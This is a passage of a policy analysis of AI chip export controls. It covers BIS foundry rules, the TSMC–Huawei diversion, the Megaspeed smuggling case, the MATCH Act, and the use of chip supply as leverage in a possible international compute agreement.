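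In January 2025 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told foundries and packaging companies to presume that any advanced logic chip was a restricted data-centre chip. JD Supra's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* lists three ways to overcome the presumption. A designer that BIS has approved or authorised can attest that the chip is below the performance limit. A foundry that packages the chip outside China and other restricted countries can verify its transistor count, as can an approved packaging company. The rule originally set the transistor limit for most chips at 30 billion, compared with the 80 billion in an Nvidia H100.

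Counting transistors is a good test because a foundry can do it from the layout without knowing who will use the chip, whereas an attestation is only as reliable as the designer who signs it. The November 2026 rule nevertheless removed two of the ways to clear a chip if the designer or its parent company is in China, the five newly controlled countries or certain others. Such a designer now generally needs BIS's approval or authorisation, so for the riskiest customers the government has taken back part of the judgement it had delegated to companies.

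### How TSMC's dies reportedly reached Huawei

The January 2025 rule followed an apparent failure of customer screening at TSMC. Since 2020, US rules had barred TSMC from making chips for Huawei without a licence. But in October 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart one of Huawei's Ascend 910B AI chips and found a die that TSMC had made. TSMC alerted the US government and stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer whose order reportedly matched the die. Sophgo denied having any direct or indirect business with Huawei.

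Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. If that is correct, Huawei got more logic dies this way than the 1.6 million it aims to make in 2026. With the die size and yield assumed earlier for the H100, 2 million working dies would take about 45,000 wafers, or 1,800 lots.

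TSMC presumably recorded the wafers in those lots in its production log under a customer's name, so an inspector who counted them would have found none missing, and nobody at TSMC would have had to hide anything. The error was about who would receive the dies. Screening compares a buyer and its known owners with a blacklist, so an unlisted intermediary can pass. TSMC also had the layout, which could have shown its engineers that the die was a large AI processor. They might even have noticed that it resembled an Ascend chip TSMC had made for Huawei before the restrictions.

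An outside laboratory discovered the problem, and only after Huawei had the dies. An agreement could make such discoveries more likely by having inspectors regularly buy AI chips on the open market and trace their dies to a foundry. These checks would come too late to stop the first deliveries, but they could limit an operation that needed years of orders.

The US response began in November 2024, when the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop shipping advanced AI chips to Chinese customers. Foundries and packagers had to comply with a new rule from 31 January 2025, according to WSGR's *New BIS Rule Expands Export Controls and Due Diligence Requirements* (2025). Under the rule, a foundry can no longer clear a large die simply because the buyer is not on a blacklist. The department also put Sophgo on the Entity List in January 2025.

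### Smuggled Nvidia chips and the Megaspeed case

Nvidia's problem is different because smugglers can buy its finished chips from dealers. CSIS cites unnamed analysts who estimate that more than a million Nvidia chips with deliberately reduced performance have reached China through grey markets since October 2022. That figure is a weak basis for estimating how much computing power China has gained, because Nvidia designed such chips to comply with US limits and could legally sell some of them in China for part of that time.

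Criminal cases give firmer evidence that smuggling is happening on a large scale. Under the Trump administration, prosecutors have charged 17 defendants in six investigations with smuggling chips worth billions of dollars, according to the US Department of Justice. Each billion dollars would buy about 33,000 H100s at $30,000 each, or 33 times the number that would defeat the MIRI draft's training limit. Courts may not accept all of the charges.

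The US government began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, after the Commerce Department noticed signs of possible diversion. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025, a month after the department asked for its records. In the same month, American agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed's premises and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. It had announced no charges against Megaspeed by late November 2026, and Megaspeed says it complies with US export rules.

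The government added Megaspeed to the Entity List in November 2026, about 17 months after Nvidia's decision, so a company can evidently act much faster than its government. But Nvidia acted only after investigators had approached it, and the two departments did not explain Nvidia's reasons or say whether all supply through dealers had stopped.

### The crackdown of November 2026

Caputo and Curi (2026), in *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China*, reported, citing anonymous sources, that President Trump had approved action against suspected diversion three times that year and that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had stalled it. According to The Business Times' *Lutnick stalled Trump crackdown on diversion of Nvidia chips to China*, when the story appeared the Commerce Department had not added anyone to the Entity List since October 2025, the longest gap in more than a decade.

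The November rule came out within a week. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it, although BIS normally writes such rules, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The rule imposes licensing and reporting duties and also restricts the renting of chips. Exporters need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere will give companies based in China, or in other countries under a US arms embargo, access to more than 12 million TPP.

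That threshold equals about 758 H100s. At the speed used earlier, they would reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 15 days. The rule combines the capacity of data centres only if they are linked, so a company might rent several blocks of this size from unconnected providers. The threshold is reasonable for the largest training runs but much too high for a treaty like MIRI's.

Exporters must also keep records of how the data centre checks its own customers. If the data centre won't provide enough information, the exporter must treat this as a warning sign and resolve it before selling. Chips already installed may need a new authorisation if their use changes. These rules create a chain of delegation in which BIS relies on the exporter, the exporter on the data centre, and the data centre on what its customers disclose about their owners. A front company could deceive all of them,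 as one allegedly deceived TSMC.

The Commerce Department then listed Megaspeed and six other firms in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, with a presumption that it would deny them licences (Qazinform, *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed*, 2026). Chris McGuire, a former White House official, argued that the listing would barely affect purchases of Nvidia chips made in Taiwan, because the department had left out a provision covering foreign-made goods. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* countered that a separate worldwide rule already covers advanced chips. Suppliers have to work out for themselves which rules apply before they ship anything.

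The crackdown coincided with allegations about Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. The Korea Times' *US Justice Dept did not open probe into Huang before reinstatement* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that he resigned on 12 November after allegations about his private life. One allegation was that he had a relationship, which he has not confirmed, with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive suspected of working with Chinese intelligence. Nvidia's board reinstated him later that month after Trump pushed for his return.

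The Justice Department had not formally investigated Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. According to Reuters' anonymous sources, the department's investigations of Megaspeed and the server maker Super Micro found no evidence that he had knowingly transferred sensitive technology to China or acted as a Chinese agent, though that could change as the investigations continue. Nvidia was not a target and had supplied documents and interviews. Even if Nvidia did nothing wrong, a rival government would be unlikely to accept these findings as verification, because the evidence came partly from the company and the president wanted Huang back.

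### When refusing a sale makes business sense

A company that cares only about profit will refuse a suspicious order if

q × F > M,

where q is the chance that the government discovers and proves a violation, F the resulting fine and other losses, and M the profit from the sale. US civil fines can reach twice the value of a transaction. If a $100 million order brings in $70 million of profit, the maximum fine of $200 million deters the company only if q exceeds 35 percent.

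Actual fines may be much lower than the maximum. In 2023 BIS fined the American disk-drive maker Seagate $300 million for selling drives worth about $1.1 billion to Huawei. The fine was a little more than twice Seagate's estimated profit on the drives, so a similar fine would deter a company only if it expected to be caught about half the time. The US government now claims that its export penalties have grown eighteen-fold since the Biden administration. Larger penalties should help deter violations, but the government gave no amounts, and the effect will be small if smugglers' suppliers rarely get caught.

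The Seagate case also shows that when one company refuses to sell, a competitor can profit. Seagate's two competitors had stopped selling to Huawei, which made Seagate the only source. ASML has no EUV competitor that could profit this way, but the three HBM makers compete with each other, so an agreement should give them all the same instruction at the same time.

A supplier loses less by refusing a suspicious buyer when chips are scarce, because it can sell the same chips to somebody else. Its loss, M, is then only the extra amount the suspicious buyer would have paid. Current shortages may therefore make Nvidia and TSMC look more dependable as monitors than they would be if they had idle capacity. If packaging shortages ease by 2027, as TrendForce expects, governments will need higher fines or better detection to keep suppliers as dependable.

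Liability can also discourage companies from asking questions, since many export offences depend on what the seller knew. The November rule partly corrects this by treating a data centre's silence as a warning sign. But a company that looks into its old sales may find evidence against itself. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) criticises the rule for "contestable assertions" about whether earlier data-centre arrangements were legal.

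Customers' demands for secrecy also discourage reporting, but governments can overcome this by requiring disclosure by law and keeping the information from other companies. It is harder to make a chipmaker independent of its own government, which grants its export licences and decides whether to prosecute it.

The government may also be too close to the company. CBS News' *Lutnick should have prevented the diversion of sensitive Nvidia AI chips* (2026) reports that critics are asking whether Lutnick's friendship with Huang weakened oversight of Nvidia. This is an allegation, but an agreement should not depend on whether it is true. Nvidia could send its reports to an international inspectorate and the Commerce Department at the same time, so that neither the company nor an American official could hold them back.

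### Remedies

Independent audits are most useful against a dishonest supplier. The auditor could compare invoices with shipments and look for unreported sales. An auditor chosen and paid by the company would have a reason to be lenient, so the inspectorate should appoint the auditor and pay for the audit from a levy on chips. Even a perfect audit of TSMC might not have exposed the Huawei orders, because the wafers and invoices could have matched. The auditor would also have needed the right to follow the dies to the customer's packager.

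Comparing suppliers' records would help more when a customer has deceived an honest supplier. If a designer had ordered 2 million AI dies but no HBM, inspectors could have asked why before TSMC delivered them all. Huawei might have escaped this check by using stockpiled HBM, but the missing purchases would still have justified an investigation. A public authority should make the comparison, because competing companies should not see one another's order books.

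Safe harbours, which protect companies that report in good faith, would address the fear of liability. US banks have to report suspicious transactions, and customers cannot sue them for doing so. Chipmakers could have the same protection, along with lower fines if they promptly reported their own mistakes. The protection should cover the report but not further sales to the same customer, or a company could report a buyer and keep supplying it. Chipmakers might also file too many reports. American financial firms file more than 4 million a year, and a chip inspectorate could not investigate even a small fraction of that number.

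Whistleblowers could reveal what a company leaves out. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes simple and ready to use, but think their effectiveness depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Employees could report privately to the inspectorate to keep trade secrets confidential. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects in large cases. A similar reward could persuade a sales manager at a server maker to report a false buyer. It would be less likely to persuade staff at a front company in China, who might know the most but would risk prosecution at home.

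### Speed, expertise and public authority

Chipmakers are attractive monitors because they already have the data and the engineers to interpret it. TSMC's existing engineers can count a chip's transistors, and Nvidia can block a customer in a day. Governments would need years to build the same expertise and would still have to ask the companies for most of the records.

Nvidia has no public mandate to decide who may have AI chips. The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026), a law firm's commentary, notes that a supplier can cut off a customer without any official notice or blacklisting. Because customers at a chokepoint may have little choice of supplier, a private refusal can have the effect of a government sanction.

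A company could instead place a temporary hold on a suspicious order and send its evidence to the inspectorate, which would have perhaps 30 days to confirm or lift the hold. This would keep most of the speed advantage, and the buyer would learn the reason and could appeal. Appeals matter because even governments' decisions are open to dispute. The Chinese technology company Alibaba calls the recent listing of its Singaporean subsidiary Apex a mistake, according to Fakti.bg's *Nvidia scandal widens*. Alibaba can ask the US government to remove Apex from a public list, but a customer on Nvidia's internal list can appeal only to Nvidia.

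In a treaty between rivals, companies should mainly supply data. Neither Beijing nor Washington would accept assurances about the other country's chips from companies such as Nvidia or Huawei, but both could use the companies' records if inspectors could check them against wafers, memory stacks and finished devices. Companies should certify only facts that inspectors can measure again, such as a transistor count. A supplier regime of allied states could delegate more to companies, since its members' courts and regulators have authority over them. The Megaspeed case suggests that these states would also have to set deadlines for their own officials.

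## Coordinating the supplier states

Each government in the chip supply chain can give orders only to companies within its jurisdiction. The Netherlands licenses ASML's exports but has no authority over SK hynix. South Korea can stop SK hynix and Samsung from selling HBM, but it cannot stop Micron. The United States has the broadest reach because it claims jurisdiction over many goods that foreign companies make with American technology.

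The number of governments that must cooperate depends on the aim. The Netherlands can deny a buyer EUV machines by itself, because the only seller, ASML, is Dutch. Denying a buyer immersion DUV machines also requires Japan's cooperation, because Nikon could otherwise take the orders. A complete count of AI chips requires the most cooperation, because every state with a relevant factory has to report. If South Korea withheld its records, the other states could not count chips that Samsung makes from start to finish.

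### Europe's limited control over ASML

ASML depends on Zeiss in Germany for optics and on its own San Diego division, formerly the American firm Cymer, for light sources. Trumpf, another German company, makes the lasers that strike droplets of tin to produce the light. EU law generally lets goods move freely between member states, so Germany would struggle to block deliveries to ASML. The United States could block exports from San Diego with an ordinary licensing rule.

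Niclas Poitiers and Tillman Schenk of the think tank Bruegel argue that Europe has leverage over Washington because Washington needs Dutch cooperation to keep ASML's machines out of China. Casteels replies that they confuse Europe with the Netherlands. Each EU country runs its own export controls, so Washington can put pressure on The Hague alone. Europe provided less than 1 percent of ASML's 2025 revenue, so European governments can't threaten to take their business elsewhere either.

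The record mostly supports Casteels. The Dutch government withdrew ASML's licence to export EUV machines to China in 2019 and restricted exports of more machines in 2023, both times under American pressure. But the United States had to ask for these restrictions, which suggests that Dutch consent had some value.

### How American rules apply to foreign goods

The United States can require a licence for a foreign-made product if controlled American parts exceed a set share of its value, usually 25 percent for goods going to China. If a €200 million machine contains €40 million of such parts, their share is 20 percent, so the rule would not cover it. According to *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill* (2026), a commentary by Amuse on X that favours President Trump, the EUV machine that ASML wanted to sell to China was below the threshold. In 2019 Secretary of State Mike Pompeo therefore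 had to take the matter to the Dutch prime minister.

The foreign direct product rule lets the United States control a foreign-made item, whatever its share of American parts, if the maker produced it with certain American technology or software, or in a factory whose main equipment was made with such technology. The Trump administration used the rule against Huawei in 2020, which is why TSMC needed a licence to make Huawei's chips. The US government has since applied a version to chipmaking equipment but exempted the Netherlands and Japan, which have their own controls.

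With this rule, Washington could require foreign chipmakers to report their output even if their governments had not signed an agreement. But American officials can't enter a factory in Taiwan or South Korea without the local government's permission, so they could punish a company for failing to report but would find it hard to verify the reports they received.

### What the allies have agreed

In January 2023 the United States, the Netherlands and Japan reached an understanding on chipmaking equipment. They never published a text, so outsiders can judge it only by the national rules that followed. Japan began requiring licences for 23 kinds of equipment in July 2023, and the Netherlands did the same for certain immersion DUV machines that September. Mint reports that in January 2024 ASML did not expect to receive any licences to sell its NXT:2000 and newer immersion machines to China that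 year. In September 2024 the Dutch government took over the licensing of two older models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, from the United States.

A licensing rule does not necessarily stop sales. Nick Brown of CTS told ChinaTalk that China imported about 90 immersion machines a year in 2024 and 2025, almost two-thirds of ASML's exports of them. The allies also have different rules on maintenance. American toolmakers may not service equipment in China's advanced chip factories, but ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron may, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* (2026).

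Pax Silica, a US-led coalition, covers more of the supply chain but requires less of its members. Its founding declaration of December 2025 supports cooperation on semiconductors, data infrastructure, software and mineral processing, as well as joint action against dumping and overproduction. KBS World's *Pax Silica* (2025) reports that the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates attended the founding summit without signing.

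The Netherlands joined Pax Silica in June 2026. The declaration is non-binding and requires no financial contribution, according to IO+'s *Netherlands joins Pax Silica amid ASML export control row* (2026). The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, announced the decision in Washington, where he also lobbied against the MATCH Act, a bill that would restrict ASML's business in China.

On 15 November 2026 the United States and nine other members signed the San Francisco Declaration. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces the text, which uses the Trump administration's term "super intelligence" for AI. The signatories agree that they should protect sensitive technologies, including the means of producing them, and critical infrastructure such as ports and data networks. They also resolve to set up working groups. The State Department proposed five, including one on supply-chain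 cooperation and one on security.

The signatories of the founding declaration reaffirm only that it is important to cooperate on their "respective policies" on enforcement, so each government keeps its own rules. The declaration doesn't oblige anyone to count AI chips, limit their number or refuse a particular sale. The national rules that followed the 2023 understanding don't count or cap chips either.

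Japan and South Korea signed in San Francisco, but two important supplier states, Taiwan and the Netherlands, were not among the ten signatories. The Netherlands was due to sign a week later, along with Germany, Sweden and the European Commission, according to Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026).

### The MATCH Act

In April 2026, members of Congress from both parties who want stricter and more uniform controls introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, which would give allies a deadline to match American restrictions on chipmaking equipment. The U.S. Senate's *MATCH Act* (2026) sets the deadline at 150 days, while the version before the House committee, *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), allows 240.

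| Step | Senate bill | House committee version |
|---|---|---|
| Officials list the equipment and factories to control | Within 60 days | Within 90 days |
| Allies adopt matching controls | Within 150 days | Within 240 days |
| Possible extension, once | Up to 90 days | Up to 60 days |
| What triggers US controls on an ally's exports | Officials certify that diplomacy has failed and that delay would materially harm US security | Officials cannot certify that every ally has complied |

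If Trump signed the Senate version on 31 December 2026, allies would have until 30 May 2027, or 28 August with the full extension. Under the House version, they would have until 28 August, or 27 October with the extension.

The bills' different triggers may matter more than their different dates. Under the Senate bill, the default controls take effect only if the administration certifies that diplomacy has failed, so an administration that wanted to avoid a quarrel with the Dutch could decline to certify. The House version imposes the controls automatically if an ally fails to comply.

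Under those default controls, the Commerce Department would restrict exports of listed equipment from the ally to anywhere in China, prohibit exports of a wider range of goods to advanced chip factories there, and require licences to service machines in those factories. Under the Senate bill, it would normally refuse the servicing licences. The House version defines servicing to include remote diagnosis, software updates and training. The countrywide restrictions exempt existing foreign-owned factories, such as Samsung's in Xi'an.

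The Commerce Department could impose the controls directly, by claiming jurisdiction over the machines, or indirectly, by restricting what a foreign company may do with essential American components. For example, it might allow light sources to be shipped from San Diego to ASML only for machines that would not go to China. Both versions also lower the threshold for American content to zero, so a single controlled part would be enough to bring a machine under American jurisdiction.

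An ally could avoid the default American controls by adopting its own. If the ally later weakened them, the United States would have 60 days to reimpose the American controls. In the House version, lenient licensing counts as weakening, so the Dutch government could not stay exempt with a strict rule that it rarely applied. The House version would expire after five years.

A compute agreement could borrow the bill's definition of a chokepoint. Equipment qualifies if no "country of concern" makes a comparable product in high volume. The Senate bill calls a Chinese machine comparable if advanced chipmakers elsewhere would be at least as willing to use it as the market leader's. Each year officials would review which equipment qualifies, so governments would notice when a chokepoint was disappearing. But the House version also names some equipment that must stay on the list whatever the review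 finds.

The annual report would list the companies that own advanced chip factories in China and similar countries. This list is the closest any of these measures comes to a register, but it would not include the number of machines or chips.

### Dutch and German objections

The Dutch government considers export control a matter of national sovereignty. *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, told reporters in Beijing on 25 November that his government was trying to prevent the bill from passing. ASML expects China to account for about 20 percent of this year's sales, down from 29 percent in 2025. *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (The Hague Insider, 2026) reports that Dutch members of parliament have warned Congress that the restrictions could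 undermine the technological lead they are meant to protect.

Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). Germany has its own industrial interest in Zeiss and Trumpf, and Zeiss has warned that the measures would burden European technology companies disproportionately. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU trade commissioner, said that "controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed". The French trade minister warned that the EU would respond if the law harmed European companies, according to The Straits Times' *EU urges US against move to restrict chip sales* (2026).

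Obeying one government could also require ASML to disobey another. China adopted decrees this year that threaten foreign companies with heavy penalties for breaking contracts to comply with foreign sanctions, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). Dutch critics also say the United States makes exceptions for its own firms. For example, Washington let Nvidia sell some advanced chips to China in return for a quarter of the proceeds.

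The bill's supporters make a good argument against uneven rules. American toolmakers have already given up servicing work that ASML and Tokyo Electron still do, and a restriction that only one country applies may merely move business to another. John Moolenaar, a sponsor, argues that China will use the imported machines to build its own industry and eventually push ASML out of the market. But using threats to secure alignment would probably make later cooperation harder. The Dutch might refuse export licences as required but be unwilling to share the ASML service data that a compute agreement would need.

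In June 1982 the Reagan administration provoked a similar dispute when it tried to stop European companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline with equipment that used American technology. Britain and France ordered their companies to honour the contracts, and Reagan lifted the sanctions that November. The case shows that allies may order companies to disobey American rules, although European governments would find it harder to resist now because ASML can't build its machines without American parts.

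The MATCH Act had not become law as of 3 December 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its version in April by 36 votes to 8. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Jim Banks's office, cites anonymous sources who said in July that a package of amendments to the Senate's annual defence bill would include the act. On 12 November the chairmen of three House committees called on Congress to pass it in the defence bill. A spokeswoman for Senator Pete Ricketts, a lead sponsor, later said she expected this to happen.

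Congress had not yet decided in early December, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised* (2026). Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, gave a chance as high as 65 percent that at least a couple of the pending chip measures would pass, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026). The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, planned to raise the act with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

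### CoCom and the Nuclear Suppliers Group

Supplier states have coordinated export controls for decades. Two of their arrangements show that much depends on which states belong and which can block a sale. The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) restricted Western exports to communist countries during the Cold War. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, formed after India tested a nuclear device in 1974, sets conditions on nuclear exports.

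| | CoCom | Nuclear Suppliers Group |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 17 at its end: NATO countries except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia | 48, including the United States, Russia and China |
| Legal basis | Informal agreement, carried out through national law | Non-binding guidelines, carried out through national law |
| Decision rule | Unanimity, including for exceptions to its embargo | Consensus on guidelines and new members |
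| Who approves a sale | All members, if the item is under embargo | The exporting government |
| Case of defection | Toshiba Machine's sales to the Soviet Union | Russia's fuel sales to India |

Any CoCom member could block another's request to sell an embargoed item, so strictness was the default. But members relied on each other's customs officers and had no joint inspectors. In the early 1980s the Japanese company Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union large machines for milling submarine propellers, with controllers from the Norwegian company Kongsberg. Toshiba Machine had described them to Japanese officials as a simpler model. CoCom learned of the sale years after delivery, from an employee of a trading company involved in it. The US Congress later banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading arm for three years.

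Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group can't veto each other's exports. In 2001 Russia supplied fuel for India's Tarapur reactors although nearly all the other members objected. Russia claimed a safety exception, and the group couldn't overrule it. China has likewise built reactors in Pakistan, arguing that it had agreed to do so before it joined the group in 2004.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group nevertheless has an advantage over CoCom as a model because it works alongside an inspectorate. Its members generally export reactors and fuel only to states that accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear activities. The suppliers decide who may buy, and IAEA inspectors check the buyers' nuclear activities. Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement follows this division of labour.

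CoCom closed in 1994, after its members lost their common adversary. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, includes Russia and, like CoCom, works by consensus, so Russia can block new controls on chipmaking equipment. This helps explain why the United States, the Netherlands and Japan reached a separate understanding. An AI agreement that included China would face the same problem if every change to its list of chips required consensus.

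### From export controls to a compute agreement

Export controls cover only goods that leave a country or that foreigners use remotely, so the largest change for members would be counting the chips they keep. Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk gives median estimates for October 2026 of more than 30 million H100-equivalents in the United States and about 1 million H100-equivalents of Chinese-designed chips in China. A regime that only denied chips to China would leave most of the world's AI computing power uncounted.

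Members would then need to report production in a common unit. Taiwan could report packaged chips by model, South Korea HBM stacks by part number, and the Netherlands machines by serial number. A joint office would compare the figures. Pax Silica's working group on supply chains could try this first with monthly totals.

The joint office would also need inspectors with the right to enter factories in every member state, including the United States. None of the allied arrangements grants that right. CoCom's experience with Toshiba Machine suggests that members should not rely on the exporting government's paperwork, even when that government is honest.

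A cap would require a decision rule as well as a number. Suppose the United States, the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan vote on requests to exceed a quota, and each independently approves 80 percent of them. If approval had to be unanimous, 33 percent of requests (0.8⁵) would pass. If three votes were enough, 94 percent would. Unanimity therefore suits exceptions, as it did in CoCom. It would be a poor rule for stopping a factory that had exceeded its quota, because the host government could veto the order.

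Members must also be able to respond when one of them breaks the rules. The MATCH Act would let Washington judge whether its allies complied without giving them the same power over Washington. Under a compute agreement, members could instead suspend shipments to any country that the joint office found in violation. If the United States exceeded its quota, for instance, the Netherlands would stop delivering EUV machines to Intel and to TSMC's factories in Arizona. The Dutch would be taking a serious risk, since the United States could retaliate by withholding light sources for the machines. The other suppliers would therefore have to commit in advance to act at the same time.

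Taiwan would need a seat, or an equivalent legal commitment, because a count without TSMC would miss most AI chips. Germany should probably take part as well, because the joint office would need its help to obtain Zeiss's delivery records and check ASML's machine count.

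## Using chip supply as inducement and sanction in negotiations

Supplier states that act together can offer chips to governments that accept limits on AI and withhold them from governments that refuse. Whether this works depends on what the other government could get without a deal. A state has reason to join an agreement if

A − C > B,

where A is the value of the access it gains, C the cost of compliance and B the value of its best alternative outside the agreement. The cost of compliance includes inspections, exposed secrets and any AI projects the state has to give up.

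### A worked case

Suppose a country without chip factories can use 100,000 H100-equivalents. As a member of the agreement, it can buy them all, and each is worth $20,000 more to the country than it costs, so A is $2 billion. Compliance costs $0.5 billion. If the country stayed outside the agreement, it could buy 10,000 chips from smugglers, but they charge so much that it would gain only $10,000 from each. B is therefore $0.1 billion, and the country is $1.4 billion better off as a member.

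The table changes one or more of these assumptions. All the figures are invented and in billions of dollars.

| Situation | Access (A) | Compliance (C) | Alternative (B) | Gain from joining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.4 |
| Smugglers can supply 40,000 chips | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| The country can also rent 60,000 chips abroad, at a gain of $15,000 each | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.2 |
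| Domestic factories can make all 100,000, at a gain of $16,000 each | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.6 | −0.1 |
| Starting case, but the country sees only a 70 percent chance that suppliers keep their promise | 1.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Smuggling, renting and distrust together | 1.4 | 0.5 | 1.3 | −0.4 |

A domestic industry is enough to make the country refuse, even though its chips are worse value than imported ones. Smuggling, remote access and distrust lead it to refuse only in combination. If a broken promise leaves the country with nothing, it should join when its confidence in the suppliers exceeds (B + C) ÷ A. This threshold is 30 percent in the starting case, but it rises to 90 percent, a level of confidence few governments would have in a foreign supplier, once the country can smuggle chips and rent computing power on the scale in the table.

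### MIRI's coalition argument

Critics of a halt to AI development object that countries that didn't join would overtake those that did. The MIRI Technical Governance Team replies that a coalition that controlled chips, chip factories and cloud access could induce most other countries to join and restrain the rest.

Members could use the coalition's supervised computing clusters for beneficial AI applications, which would make access more valuable. Richer members would give technical help and share expenses to lower the cost of compliance. The United States and China would do much of the early monitoring, when there are the most outsiders to watch. The team accepts that small countries may still hesitate, because monitoring is expensive relative to their economies and they have little intelligence capacity.

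Most of the measures make staying outside the coalition less attractive. Besides denying outsiders chips and chipmaking equipment, as in Article VI, the coalition would ban imports of their AI services and restrict their supply of raw materials. It would also control cloud access so that outsiders couldn't rent chips instead. Members would forbid their citizens and companies to fund, teach or equip banned research anywhere. Chips already outside the coalition would break or become obsolete, so the disadvantage of refusing to join would grow each year.

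If an outsider still moved towards superintelligence, the coalition would escalate from sanctions to cyber operations, and then to seizing or disabling hardware. In extreme cases it would destroy the project. By then the coalition would no longer be offering a bargain, although the threat of force may influence whether a government joins in the first place.

The team cites North Korea and Iran as examples of how other states can respond to a dangerous weapons programme. North Korea is an awkward precedent because sanctions did not stop it, and the team believes that a single reckless superintelligence project could cause human extinction. Its argument depends on chips being much harder to make than bombs. The team thinks an outsider would find it virtually impossible to produce state-of-the-art AI hardware if the coalition included the United States, China and their close allies. It concedes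 that outsiders could in time make up for scarce chips with better algorithms, but expects this to take a state with little compute many years.

The coalition would also have to choose between selling chips and hosting them. Once it has delivered all 100,000 chips in the worked case, it can withhold only replacements. If it hosted the chips in a supervised cluster, it could cut off access in a day, which is a stronger sanction. But a government facing that risk would need much more confidence in the supplier.

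### China and the H200

In MIRI's argument, China is a founding member of the coalition, so the coalition's control over chips can't induce it to join. The offer to Beijing has to succeed while the United States and its allies control supply without Chinese help.

Sales of Nvidia's H200, which has the H100's processor and more memory, give some evidence of how much Beijing values access to American chips. In late 2025 the United States let Nvidia sell the H200 in China in return for 25 percent of the revenue, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant (*Инструмент не для всех*). American officials license the sales case by case. CFR, an American think tank, cites a Reuters report from May 2026 that Washington had cleared sales to about ten major buyers. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, and that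 there had been "a paucity of orders" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

Bessent attributed the few orders to China's effort to build its own chips, but they don't show that Chinese developers have enough computing power. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under President Biden, told the Los Angeles Times that leaders of top Chinese laboratories openly complain of a shortage, and that some doubt they will ever catch their American competitors. But *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, points out that Beijing can approve imports selectively or make companies buy domestic chips alongside imported ones. In a negotiation, how much the government values the chips matters more than how much the laboratories do, and the government seems willing to accept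 a shortage now to gain independence later.

Washington has also weakened its own offer. It gave China access to the H200 in exchange for a share of the revenue, so Beijing would have little reason to accept limits on AI in return for the same chip. The United States could still offer newer chips, but President Trump told Fox News in November that it might sell Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China in two or three years, once it was no longer the most advanced. If Beijing expects to get those chips anyway, it will not concede much for them now.

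China would also have to give up a lot to comply. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". Anna Sytnik, a Russian political scientist quoted by Kommersant, thinks Beijing could regard controls on chip supplies or computing clusters as an attempt to lock in the American lead in the name of safety. She expects Washington to object because the same controls would restrict American progress.

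American restraint might therefore be worth more to Beijing than American chips. The MIRI draft would provide that restraint, since its training limits bind both countries. But Trump ruled it out after the September summit, telling reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

### States without a chip industry

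Malaysia and the Gulf states want large data centres but cannot make advanced AI chips. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) described one option for the Trump administration as a series of government-to-government deals that would use chip exports as leverage in broader negotiations. A supplier could ask such a state to register its chips and admit inspectors, and the state would have few other sources of chips unless China began to export AI chips in quantity.

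These governments have reason to doubt the supplier's promise. Biden's AI Diffusion Rule set conditions for exporting AI chips to most of the world, and Trump scrapped it in May 2025, months after its publication. The licensing rule of November 2026 made it harder for a Malaysian company to import chips than for an American cloud provider in Malaysia. A government that relied on such a provider would have computing power inside its borders but little control over it.

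States without a chip industry are the easiest to persuade, but their membership matters less than China's because they are unlikely to train the most capable systems soon. They matter mostly as places where others could hide, rent or resell chips, so suppliers should mainly ask them for accurate registers and checks on foreign customers. These demands are less burdensome than a ban on training, which keeps C low.

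### What the two governments have discussed

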